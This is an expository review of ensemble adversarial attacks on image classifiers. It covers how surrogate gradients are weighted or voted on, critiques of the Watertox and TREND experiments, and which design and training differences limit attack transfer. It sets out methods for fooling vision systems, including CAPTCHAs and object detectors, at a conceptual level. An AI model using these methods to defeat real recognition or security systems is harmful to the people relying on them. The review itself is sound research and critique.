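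In the last two columns of the table, the method stays the same and AlexNet is added. This raised the fooling ratio by 9 points on GoogLeNet and 1.5 on ResNet-152, but lowered it by 3 on VGG-19. The ratios moved in the same directions for Liu, Zhong and colleagues' variants, so the pattern holds for a second kind of optimiser. But training on ResNet-152 alone gave 63.5% on GoogLeNet, nearly as high as the pair, so AlexNet may not have been the best network to add.

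Results from the dynamic method also give evidence on whether GoogLeNet is unusually hard to fool. Direct attacks fooled GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 at nearly the same rate, 93.3% and 92.9%. Patterns made on VGG-16 transferred better to GoogLeNet than to ResNet-152.

### Later ways of sharing out the pattern

Since 2023, adaptive weights have appeared mostly in image-specific attacks and in printed patches, and the methods differ in which surrogate they weight more heavily. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) gives more weight to a surrogate whose gradient also works well on the other surrogates. Min-max weighting instead favors the surrogate that is hardest to fool, whose gradient may not help against other networks.

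Two other methods both reduce the influence of surrogates with large losses, but with opposite effects. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) computes perturbations on vision transformers. Its attack raises the loss, so a large loss means the perturbation already fools the network, and the rule shifts effort towards the networks that still classify correctly. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead minimises the loss. A large loss therefore means that the patch is failing, and the rule shifts effort away from the hardest detectors, the reverse of what Wang, Zhang and colleagues do. The rule may keep one difficult detector from dominating the patch, but it also gives up some of the protection against the worst case.

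Another approach is to choose surrogates by how similar their gradients are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, optimised a surface texture to hide an object from several detectors. They found that surrogates with very similar gradients add little variety, while those with strongly diverging gradients conflict, so they look for surrogates with moderately similar gradients. Their result is for a texture on one object rather than a pattern added to every image.

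Recent work on UAPs has relied more on the choice of surrogates than on learned weights. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), for example, uses an ensemble of encoders from CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works with seven networks that turn microscope images of tissue into numerical features, which a small classifier then uses. Every eight steps, the attack switches at random to another surrogate from a fixed pool instead of combining the surrogates' losses, so no surrogate can outweigh the others within a single step.

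Even a pattern made with only one of these networks transferred well. It cut that network's accuracy to 12.3% and lowered the accuracy of two others from 97.2% to 25.5% and from 96.4% to 48.7%. When Wang, Yang and colleagues enlarged the pool, the attack transferred more broadly and evenly to networks outside it but did less damage to each network inside it. Networks in the pool still lost much more accuracy than those outside.

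## Letting networks vote on the sign of each pixel

Min-max weights and the non-target loss both adjust how much each surrogate counts, to limit any one surrogate's dominance. A simpler remedy is to ignore the size of the gradients and use only their signs. Each surrogate's sign counts as one vote to raise or lower a pixel value, and the attacker follows the majority.

### Adding gradients or counting signs

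Write gⱼ for the input gradient of surrogate j and wⱼ for its weight. An attacker who averages the losses takes the first of these steps, and an attacker who holds a vote takes the second:

- Averaging: ε · sign( Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ )
- Voting: ε · sign( Σⱼ wⱼ sign(gⱼ) )

Averaging and voting both end by taking a sign, so neither moves a pixel value by more than ε. Voting also takes the sign of each network's gradient before adding. Suppose four equally weighted surrogates have gradients of +0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 at one pixel value. The average is +0.125, so averaging moves the value up. Voting moves it down, by three votes to one. A small move down raises three of the four losses, but it lowers the first network's loss by more than the other three gain together. Voting therefore accepts a lower total loss to raise the loss on more networks.

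The table below illustrates the effect over a whole image. Its figures are calculated rather than measured, and assume three surrogates with unrelated gradients, normally distributed gradient entries and losses that are linear over the step. Each figure is the rise in one surrogate's loss, as a share of the rise from attacking that surrogate alone.

| Rule | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
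| Averaging, gradients of equal size | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Averaging, A's gradient much larger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting, in either case | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting makes equal progress on all three networks no matter how large A's gradient is, but it reduces progress by about an eighth when the gradients are already similar in size.

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied this rule to ordinary training in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*. They split the training of one network over many machines. Each machine sends only the signs of its gradient, which needs 32 times less communication than full precision, and a server returns the majority sign for each component. Because each machine has only one vote, a faulty machine can't ruin the result by sending enormous numbers, as it could if the server took an average. They proved that training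 still converges when just under half of the machines rescale, randomise or reverse their gradients.

The proof assumes that all the machines estimate the same gradient and that their estimates are distributed symmetrically around the true value, with a single peak. Surrogates may not meet this assumption. When it holds, an estimated sign is never more likely to be wrong than right. Bernstein and colleagues give an example where it fails. If the estimate of a gradient entry is +50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, its mean is +4.1, but its sign is negative nine times out of ten, so a vote tends to go the wrong way. Surrogates with different designs have different gradients rather than noisy copies of the target's, so their majority vote isn't guaranteed to point in a useful direction.

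### What a vote discards

A network's gradient can be large at a pixel because it is large everywhere, which lets that network dominate the others, or because the network's output depends heavily on that pixel. Voting discards both kinds of information, so a network that hardly responds to a pixel counts as much there as one whose output depends on it.

This matters because some signs are more important than others. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) tested the single-step attack with only some of the gradient's signs correct, using one network and 1,000 images for each of three datasets. Getting the signs right on the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients was enough to make the networks misclassify about 70% of images. A vote that is right on most pixels could still be wrong on many of these high-gradient values. But they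 also found that the gradient entries were fairly similar in size, which limits how much the vote loses.

The loss could be greater when convolutional networks and transformers vote together. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), the two kinds of network rely on very different areas of an image, and convolutional networks often focus on areas that a vision transformer neglects. In such an area, the transformer's signs may be little more than noise, but each still counts as a full vote. The paper's method instead uses the location of each network's attention, merging gradients from the areas that the surrogates attend to with gradients from the areas they neglect. In tests of image-specific attacks, it beat two adaptive ensemble attacks by averages of 15.0% and 9.6%.

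A compromise between summing and voting is to divide each surrogate's gradient by its own average size before adding. This prevents a network with large gradients from dominating the sum, but preserves information about which pixels affect that network most. In the example with +0.9, if the first network's gradients are ten times as large as the others' everywhere, rescaling turns +0.9 into +0.09 and the sum becomes negative, as in the vote. If the first network's gradients are usually no larger than the others', +0.9 means that the network is especially sensitive to that pixel, and the sum stays positive.

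An even number of surrogates can also produce a tied vote. The sign of zero is zero, so the step doesn't change a tied pixel value. With four equally weighted surrogates whose signs are unrelated, 6 of the 16 possible outcomes are ties, so the step leaves 37.5% of the pixel values unchanged. An attacker can avoid this by using an odd number of surrogates or a rule for breaking ties.

### When another voter helps

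Equal progress on the surrogates is useful only if it carries over to the target, a network the attacker cannot inspect. A surrogate's vote is therefore correct when it matches the sign of the target's gradient. The next table also uses invented accuracies for illustration. The voters are independent unless otherwise noted in the row, so one voter's mistakes don't help predict another's.

| Accuracy of each voter | Accuracy of the majority |
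|---|---|
| 60% (one voter) | 60.0% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 64.8% |
| 60%, 60%, 60%, always voting alike | 60.0% |
| 60%, 60%, 50% | 60.0% |
| 60%, 60%, 40% | 55.2% |
| 70%, 60%, 60% | 69.6% |
| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, ties broken at random | 64.8% |
| Five voters at 60% | 68.3% |

The figure of 64.8% is the chance that all three voters are right, 0.6³ = 0.216, plus the chance that exactly two are, 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Replacing one voter with a coin toss removes the whole gain, and so does making the three vote alike. If two voters have accuracy p and a third has accuracy q, the majority is right with probability

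p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is greater than p only when q is above one half. A very different architecture is likely to make different mistakes, which helps, but its vote must still be right about the target more often than chance. If its vote is no better than chance, the attack is no better than with one voter, and if its vote is usually wrong, the attack is worse.

Even an informative voter can make the vote less accurate if another voter is much better. A majority vote between one voter that is right 70% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time is slightly less accurate than the 70% voter alone. Unequal weights could correct this, but the attacker would need to know which surrogate best predicts a hidden target.

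A small gain in accuracy can still matter. If the target's loss is linear and the votes are equally accurate on large and small gradients, votes with accuracy *a* achieve a fraction 2*a* − 1 of the largest possible rise in loss. Raising accuracy from 60% to 64.8% increases that fraction from 20% to 29.6%, or by almost half.

An accuracy of 60% is optimistic for real networks. For normally distributed gradient entries, it requires a cosine of about 0.31 between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found cosines close to zero between their five ImageNet networks. A cosine of 0.03 gives an accuracy of about 51%, which a majority vote of three independent surrogates raises to 51.5%. The vote therefore increases the share of the largest possible rise from 2% to 3%. In the linear example near the start, these shares would shift the score by 0.12 and 0.18, compared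 with about 0.015 for random changes.

### A direct comparison with averaging

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, compared voting with averaging directly. They wanted to know how best to attack a defence made of several networks, so they used the target networks themselves as surrogates. The defence outputs the class that most of its networks predict. One of their ensembles contains three ResNet-18s trained on small colour photographs. The first receives normal images, while the other two receive images reduced to one bit and two bits per colour channel.

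When the researchers averaged the gradients, the resulting signs were almost identical to those of one of the three networks, an effect they called "gradient domination". When the networks voted instead, the signs no longer followed any single network. At a budget of 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.6/255, voting succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as averaging and was the best method on every ensemble tested. At around 0.03, or 7.7/255, the other methods did nearly as well.

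This is good evidence that dominance weakens averaging and that voting corrects this. However, the comparison favours voting, because an attack succeeds by fooling a majority of the networks, and voting spreads the perturbation's effect over a majority. A perturbation made by averaging fails if it fools only one of three networks, even if it fools that one completely. The experiment also doesn't test transfer, since every target took part in the vote. The gap between voting and averaging closed at a budget below the 10/255 used in most UAP experiments, but UAPs are harder to find than image-specific perturbations, so voting might still help at 10/255.

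Ravikumar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that changes a pixel value only when all the networks agree on the sign. It became less effective as they added networks, because unanimous agreement becomes rarer. If the signs are unrelated, three networks agree on 25% of pixel values and five on only 6%. Their formula for this rule would increase every pixel value on which the networks agree, even when they all voted to decrease it, but this is presumably a misprint.

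Their measurements of transfer suggest which voters would be nearly redundant. Among ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights, about 90% of the perturbed photographs that fooled one also fooled another. Such networks may vote nearly alike, which would put them close to the table's row for voters that always agree. To build a defence, Ravikumar and colleagues chose three networks between which perturbations transferred poorly, and the ensemble was 1.3 times as robust as its best member alone. Very different surrogates are likewise harder for an attacker to fool all at once, a trade-off that later work states as a theorem.

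Other methods deal with conflicting gradients without reducing them to votes. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) compares each surrogate's gradient g with the mean m of the other surrogates' gradients. If their signs disagree on more than half of the pixel values, the method removes the part of g that points along m:

g ← g − ( g · m / ‖m‖² ) m

The surrogate then no longer opposes the others, and the rest of its gradient keeps its full size. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) instead extracts directions to which several surrogates are sensitive and takes the sign of those. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) keeps the average but reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients during the attack. It also measures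 the cosine between the sign patterns of different networks. That cosine equals twice the share of matching signs minus one, so it would show how often two surrogates give a pixel the same sign.

### Watertox

*Watertox* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack whose central idea is voting across very different architectures. One intended use is making CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The voting networks come from the VGG, DenseNet, AlexNet and ConvNeXt families. The attack first moves every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then adds 0.4 in the same direction wherever the gradient is larger than a threshold, so the total change can reach 0.5.

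In the published equations, both stages use the gradient at the original image, so the second stage only enlarges part of the first stage's step. Watertox is therefore a single-step attack with two step sizes. Gao and colleagues argue that fewer than half of the gradient entries can exceed the average size. That holds for a normal distribution, where about 43% do, but not in general. For example, three of the four values 0, 1, 1 and 1 exceed their average.

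The equations also leave it unclear whether Watertox uses voting at all. A separate formula defines the vote, but both stages take the sign of the gradient of a weighted sum of losses, which is averaging. Even if the code uses the vote to set the direction of the change, the size of the summed gradient determines which pixels receive the extra 0.4, so a network that dominates the sum could still determine where most of the change goes.

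Gao and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class. All figures in the table below are percentages. The usual accuracies come from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, which documents a standard collection of trained networks. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of correctly classified images that the attack then made the network misclassify.

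| Network | Usual accuracy | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Families that voted** | | | | |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 28.8 | 1.0 | 96.5 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 40.2 | 1.0 | 97.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 65.2 | 4.6 | 92.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 8.4 | 87.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 93.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 52.8 | 5.8 | 89.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.4 | 70.6 | 16.0 | 77.3 |
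| **Held out** | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 38.7 | 0.5 | 98.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 57.8 | 2.5 | 95.7 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 60.6–76.2 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 97.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 63.3 | 2.0 | 96.8 |
| MobileNet V3 Small | 67.7 | 49.1 | 0.5 | 99.0 |
| MobileNet V3 Large | 74.0 | 63.7 | 1.2 | 98.1 |

ShuffleNet and MobileNet are small convolutional networks built to run on hardware with limited computing power. PyTorch lists four sizes of ShuffleNet V2, and Gao and colleagues do not say which one they used.

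The attack's success rate averaged 97.6% on the held-out networks, compared with 90.7% on the families that took part in the vote. This is surprising because, in the experiments described so far, perturbations nearly always worked best on the networks used to compute them. The attack fooled AlexNet, which took part in the vote, less often than any of the six held-out networks. This could happen if the changes were so large that they damaged the images for any network, and the held-out networks happened to tolerate damage less well. Random changes of the same size would have tested this, but Gao and colleagues report no such control.

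#### The size of the change

Gao and colleagues never define the scale for 0.5, so it is unclear whether the changes are that large. For networks in its collection, PyTorch specifies scaling pixel values to between 0 and 1, then subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225.

If the attack works on values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.5 is half the brightness range, or 127.5 grey levels, which is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey square. If the attack works after the division, 0.5 corresponds to about 29 grey levels, still nearly twice the limit of 16 that Dong and colleagues allowed and almost three times the usual 10 for UAPs. On either scale, the attack allows unusually large changes, so its success rates are not comparable with those of earlier experiments.

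Another problem is that the networks were less accurate than normal even before the attack. AlexNet classified 9.7% of images correctly instead of its usual 56.5%, and every other network's accuracy was also lower than usual, by 6 to about 50 percentage points or more. Chance cannot explain these gaps, because the standard error with 1,000 images is at most 1.6 points. The most likely cause is incorrect preparation of the images, which PyTorch warns can lower accuracy. If the pixel values were not divided by the standard deviation, they stayed between 0 and 1, and the larger reading of 0.5 would be correct.

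Whatever the cause, most of the networks were already failing on many ordinary photographs. ShuffleNet recognised only 112 out of 1,000, which is an unusual sample to test an attack on, and a network working so far from its normal conditions may be easier to fool. The results therefore do not show how well Watertox works on networks that are functioning properly.

#### The comparison with a rival

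Gao and colleagues compared Watertox with NI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, which they ran for three steps on one surrogate at a time. They limited its pixel changes to 0.1 and wrote that Watertox stayed within the same limit. But their success rates for Watertox in this comparison match those in the main tables, where the limit was 0.5. Watertox could apparently change pixel values by five times as much as NI-FGSM, whichever scale they used.

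Adding three families of surrogates and allowing five times the change gained Watertox little on ResNet-152. Gao and colleagues report 97.5% for Watertox and 95.6% for NI-FGSM's best case, but elsewhere give 92.39% for NI-FGSM with VGG-11 as the surrogate. The two NI-FGSM figures fit a single result in which ResNet-152 still classified 44 of the 1,000 images correctly. That is a 95.6% error rate over all images and a 92.39% success rate over the 578 that it first got right. Watertox left 25 images correctly classified, so it fooled ResNet-152 on only 19 more images than NI-FGSM did.

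Gao and colleagues also report a "consistent 98.71%" success rate for Watertox across all targets, but that figure is for ResNet-18 alone. Their headline reduction in accuracy of up to 98.8% is MobileNet V3 Large's error rate after the attack, and that model's accuracy fell by 62.5 points.

#### Removing one voter

Gao and colleagues' evidence for diversity comes from an ablation, in which they repeated the attack with one of four voters removed each time to see how much each contributed. The table gives the mean success rate over the six held-out networks and the number of images these networks still classified correctly, out of a total of 2,838 before the attack. The numbers of images are calculated from the published success rates.

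| Voters | Mean success rate | Still correct, of 2,838 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.61% | 70 |
| Without VGG-11 | 97.48% | 66 |
| Without DenseNet | 97.37% | 74 |
| Without AlexNet | 97.51% | 69 |
| Without ConvNeXt | 97.37% | 74 |

Removing a network never changes the mean fooling rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The attack fools slightly more images in total when either VGG-11 or AlexNet is removed. Gao and colleagues point out that without VGG-11, the rate on ShuffleNet drops from 97.32% to 95.54%, a difference of two images out of 112. They attribute this to VGG's small filters, which they think help against networks that rely on local detail. They do not explain why the attack fools ResNet-152 on eight more images without VGG-11.

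They interpret the small differences as a sign of resilience and "synergy" between the architectures. But the same differences would appear if the voters were redundant, or if the change to the image was so large that almost any direction would fool almost any network. With success rates near 97%, it is hard to measure how much a useful voter contributes.

This ablation is uninformative because of how the vote works. In the calculation above, four equally accurate, independent voters are right exactly as often as three, because the fourth only creates or breaks ties. If Watertox gives its four voters equal weight, removing one should make almost no difference even if diversity works as intended. Reducing the ensemble to a single voter, or replacing ConvNeXt with another VGG, would have been more useful.

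#### What "universal" means here

Watertox's perturbations are meant to be universal over models, not over images. The method computes a new pattern for every image, although the paper's title refers to "universal attacks". Each pattern takes about a second to compute on a laptop's graphics processor. The theoretical part of the paper states a condition for one fixed pattern that works on most images and all models, but the method never computes such a pattern. The paper gives no proof for its guarantee of a minimum success rate on every possible target.

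The models are also less varied than the paper suggests, since all thirteen are convolutional networks. Gao and colleagues expect ConvNeXt to make the perturbations effective against attention-based models, but ConvNeXt has no attention layers, and they didn't test any transformers. Those tests matter because Wang, Ge and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that ensemble attacks were consistently strong on convolutional networks but more variable on transformers.

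### What a fair test of voting would need

*Watertox* doesn't compare voting with averaging, and Ravikumar and colleagues compared them only on the networks they attacked. A fair test would keep the surrogates, images, number of steps and budget fixed and change only the rule for combining gradients. It should include averages of rescaled gradients as well as plain averages. If voting beats the plain average but not the rescaled one, its advantage comes from keeping any one network from dominating, and ignoring how much each pixel matters adds nothing.

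The perturbation budget should be given in grey levels and kept low enough that success rates stay well below 100%. Random patterns of the same size should serve as a control, and the networks should reach their usual accuracy on clean images. The experimenter could separate the effect of diversity from that of the number of voters by starting with three surrogates from one family and replacing one with an equally accurate network from another. The targets should include relatives of the surrogates, unrelated convolutional networks and transformers. Measuring how often each surrogate's signs match the target's would also show whether the new network helps predict those signs or only differs from the other surrogates.

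For UAPs, the order of voting and combining images also matters. The attacker can hold a vote on each image and add up the results, or average each network's gradient over many images and then hold one vote. The first method can fail as in Bernstein and colleagues' example, where many weak gradients outvote a few strong ones that matter more. The second still gives each network one vote, but images with stronger gradients count for more in that vote. A test of voting for UAPs would need to try both methods, applying each resulting fixed pattern to images not used to compute it.

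## Which differences between 69 networks reduce transfer

A new surrogate adds useful variety to an ensemble only if it differs from the others in ways that affect how attacks transfer, and this can't reliably be judged from a network's name. VGG-F, for example, behaved like CaffeNet rather than like VGG-16. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured these differences by attacking 69 networks and testing each set of attacked images on the other 68. They then looked for design features that predicted how well the attacks transferred.

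### A score based on transfer

For each pair of networks, A and B, they took the N images that both classified correctly. They perturbed every image using A and tested the results on B, then swapped the two networks. Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), is the natural logarithm of the average success rate in the two directions:

SAT(A, B) = log( 100 × (errors of A on images perturbed using B + errors of B on images perturbed using A) / 2N )

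Suppose networks A and B both classify the same 4,000 images correctly. A misclassifies 400 of them when they are perturbed using B, and B misclassifies 1,200 when they are perturbed using A. The average success rate is 1,600 / 8,000, or 20%, and the score is the natural log of 20, about 3.0. The highest possible score is the natural log of 100, about 4.6. If nothing transfers, the success rate is zero, which has no logarithm, so a small constant replaces it.

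The average hides any asymmetry, such as the difference between 10% and 30% in this example. SAT also defines similarity as transfer, so a high score can't explain why attacks transfer between two networks. The scores are informative only when compared with something else, such as the networks' designs.

Hwang and colleagues chose networks with ImageNet accuracy between 79% and 83%, so that differences in accuracy would not drive the results. They left out networks with extra training data, unusual input sizes or training that imitates another network. The attack took 50 small gradient steps on 5,000 validation images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. That sample is large enough, since the success rate for one pair of networks varied between samples of this size with a standard deviation of only 0.77 percentage points.

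The choice of networks limits how far the results apply to universal perturbations. The accuracy band excludes AlexNet, GoogLeNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, which served as surrogates or targets in most of the UAP experiments described so far. ResNets fall within the band only with newer training, since even ResNet-152 reaches only 78.3% with PyTorch's usual weights. The perturbations are also image-specific, and an attack with 50 steps and no momentum is likely to fit its surrogate closely. The success rates are therefore much lower than those in the UAP tables, and only the ranking of design differences might also hold for UAPs.

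### What predicted the scores

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, including its base architecture, input layer, input resolution, normalisation, activation function and types of attention and convolution. For every pair of networks, they recorded which components differed and trained a regression model made of many decision trees, whose outputs are summed, to predict the SAT score from those differences. They then shuffled the values of one component at a time. The more shuffling a component changed the predictions, the more important they judged it to be.

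Differences in base architecture, for example between convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers, reduced transfer most. The input layer and input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately to save computation, mattered little.

This ranking is rough because the components tend to occur together. All ten pure transformers use the same normalisation and the same activation function, a combination that only one of the 39 convolutional networks shares. The regression cannot separate the effects on transfer of two components that nearly always change together. Some labels are also debatable. PiT-S counts as a transformer, while its larger sibling PiT-B counts as a hybrid. Networks designed by automatic search have their own categories, which describe how the networks were found rather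 than how they work.

ConvNeXt-T is the only convolutional network of the 69 that uses the transformers' normalisation and activation function. Hwang and colleagues sorted the networks into ten clusters with similar scores, and ConvNeXt-T was in a cluster with networks such as Swin-T, a transformer that starts from small patches and merges them in stages. A network can therefore resemble transformers without any attention layers. This partly supports Gao and colleagues' hope that ConvNeXt would help *Watertox* against attention-based models, at least those of Swin's type.

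Input resolution may matter partly because Hwang and colleagues resize the attacked image when the target network takes a different image size. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found that resizing can significantly reduce transfer, so they cropped or padded their images instead. Of the 69 networks, 18 take images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 16 of these make up three entire clusters. Resizing could therefore cause some of the apparent effect of design differences. Shared training could also contribute, since several of the 16 are custom designs from the same software library.

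Networks from different clusters also make slightly different mistakes on ordinary photographs. Averaging the outputs of five networks from one cluster gave an error rate 12.6% lower than the average of their individual error rates. The reduction was 14.1% for five networks from five different clusters and 14.0% for five picked at random. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that attacks made with four surrogates from mixed families generally transferred better than attacks made with four from one family.

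### Depth and width

None of the 13 components records depth or width, so the regression cannot show whether either affects transfer. The clusters give indirect evidence, because some contain several sizes of the same design. In the table below, DeiT is a vision transformer with an improved training recipe, XCiT is a transformer that applies attention across channels, and ResMLP is an architecture similar to MLP-Mixer.

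| Networks | Main differences in design | Same cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | Depth | Yes |
| ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 | Width | Yes |
| DeiT-S and DeiT-B | Width | Yes |
| XCiT-T12 and XCiT-M24 | Depth, width, patch size | Yes |
| ViT-S and ViT-B | Width, patch size (16 and 32 pixels) | No |
| ResMLP-S24 and ResMLP-B24 | Width, patch size (16 and 8 pixels) | No |
| ResNet-101 and ResNet-101-C | Input layer | No |

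Networks that differ only in depth or width fall in the same cluster. The two pairs that share a family name but fall in different clusters also differ in patch size. Patch size is a more likely cause of the split than width, because DeiT-S and DeiT-B share a cluster. Clusters are a coarse measure, however, because Hwang and colleagues fixed their number at ten and the pairwise scores show only a weak block pattern. Perturbations may therefore transfer poorly even between two networks in the same cluster.

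Su and colleagues tested depth more directly, measuring transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. With an iterated attack, transfer between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet or VGG family was close to 100%, although the DenseNets also differed in width. Transfer to other families was often much lower. The attack used a very large budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 grey levels. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, perturbations still transferred more easily within a family.

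The VGG networks were the exception, since their perturbations transferred well to all the other families. VGG-16's perturbations fooled Inception v2 far more often than Inception v2's fooled VGG-16. This agrees with the first cross-network table for UAPs, in which VGG networks were the best surrogates, but not with the 2023 rerun, in which ResNet-152 was the best.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures and tested transfer from four small surrogates to eight larger targets, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. Their attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and adds momentum. The table shows each target's accuracy under attack, in percent, so lower figures mean better transfer. All the networks in the table had ordinary training.

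| Target | Clean images | From DenseNet-121 | From EfficientNet-B0 | From MobileNetV2 | From ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 74.8 | 8.5 | 15.1 | 27.0 | 34.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2 | 26.0 | 14.4 | 37.7 | 41.8 |
| ViT-Base | 83.8 | 53.1 | 43.9 | 60.4 | 33.9 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.1 | 18.6 | 5.4 | 21.3 | 26.3 |

For the first three targets, the best surrogate was the smaller network from the same family, even when the two differed greatly in size. EfficientNet-B7, for example, has more than twelve times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B0. The ViT pair comes closest to isolating the effect of width, because ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base have the same number of layers and the same patch size, but ViT-Base is four times as wide. ViT-Tiny was still a better surrogate for ViT-Base than any convolutional network was.

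MobileNetV3-Large is an exception to this pattern. EfficientNet-B0 was by far the best surrogate for it, and MobileNetV2 was only the third-best. Awad and colleagues attribute this to design elements that MobileNetV3 shares with EfficientNet. Shared design elements seem to matter more for transfer than a shared name.

Depth may still affect how good a surrogate is in general. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), perturbations made on ResNet-18 transferred better to several targets than those made on ResNet-101. One of these targets was ResNet-50, which shares its type of building block with ResNet-101 but not with ResNet-18. If a difference in depth or block type were the main obstacle, ResNet-101 should have been the better surrogate for ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues' balanced ensemble fooled ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 equally easily.

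### Why the input layer might matter

A ResNet's first layer uses 7-by-7-pixel filters that move two pixels at a time, so between 9 and 16 overlapping filter positions cover each pixel away from the border. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, each pixel belongs to only one patch, and the effect of changing it depends on its place within that patch. The gradient, and any perturbation computed from it, may therefore follow a 16-pixel grid that does not match the structure of a network with overlapping filters or another patch size.

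This would explain why ViT-S and ViT-B separate, and why the two ResMLPs do too. It would also explain why the two XCiTs stay together despite their different patch sizes, since an XCiT builds its patches gradually with stacks of overlapping 3-by-3 filters. But no one has tested this explanation on these networks, for example by retraining them with only the patch size changed.

ResNet-101-C comes closer to such a test. Of the 13 components, only its input layer differs from ResNet-101's, with three layers of 3-by-3 filters replacing the 7-by-7 filters, but it falls into a different cluster. Its weights also come from a different software project, GluonCV, so different training could be the reason. But when Hwang and colleagues checked a GluonCV version of ResNeXt-50, it fell into the same cluster as the ordinary version, so the input layer is the more likely cause for ResNet-101-C.

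Hwang and colleagues also point to spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image. Smooth shading has low frequency, and texture that alternates from pixel to pixel has high frequency. Earlier research found that attention tends to smooth out rapid changes, while convolution tends to emphasise them. A finely textured perturbation might therefore disturb a convolutional network but be mostly smoothed out in a transformer.

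Their own check gives little support to the idea that convolutional networks and transformers differ mainly in their response to fine texture. They repeated the measurement on eight networks with an attack limited to low frequencies and found similar scores. If the idea were right, removing the fine texture should have brought the two types of network closer together.

### Redesigning a network or retraining it

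To compare the effects of design and training, Hwang and colleagues measured SAT between versions of the same network. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with different random starting weights, then with different settings such as the learning rate. They also collected versions with different training regimes, which varied in image augmentation, supervision or other major parts of training. Reversing the logarithm turns the average SAT scores into approximate success rates.

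| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50: score | ResNet-50: success rate | ViT-S: score | ViT-S: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 | 69% | 4.21 | 67% |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 | 57% | 4.22 | 68% |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26% | 3.44 | 31% |

The average score between the 69 architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15%. Percentages calculated this way are probably a little low, because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean. For example, two pairs with success rates of 5% and 45% have an ordinary average of 25% but a geometric mean of 15%.

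Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks more diverse than training does, but their figures can also be read as showing a large effect of training. Changing only ResNet-50's training regime cut the success rate by 43 points, from 69% to 26%. The average between different designs is only 11 points lower than 26%, and some of those networks also differ in how they were trained. However, the ResNet-50 regimes were more varied than those of the 69 networks, and included training on a billion-scale collection of unlabelled images. The experiment did not compare different designs trained in exactly the same way, a comparison that would separate the two effects.

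Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, ran a more systematic comparison on networks that distinguish real faces from manipulated ones. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six backbones (the main body of the network), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. Three backbones were convolutional and three were transformers.

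This design let them compare pairs that shared one property with pairs that did not, with the other properties held fixed. They used two attacks, each with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks, and CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

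| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |

An identical backbone helped transfer most under AutoAttack, but under CW-EOT, shared pretraining and shared training images each helped more. Under both attacks, being the same broad type of network helped less than shared pretraining, although the type comparison excludes pairs with identical backbones.

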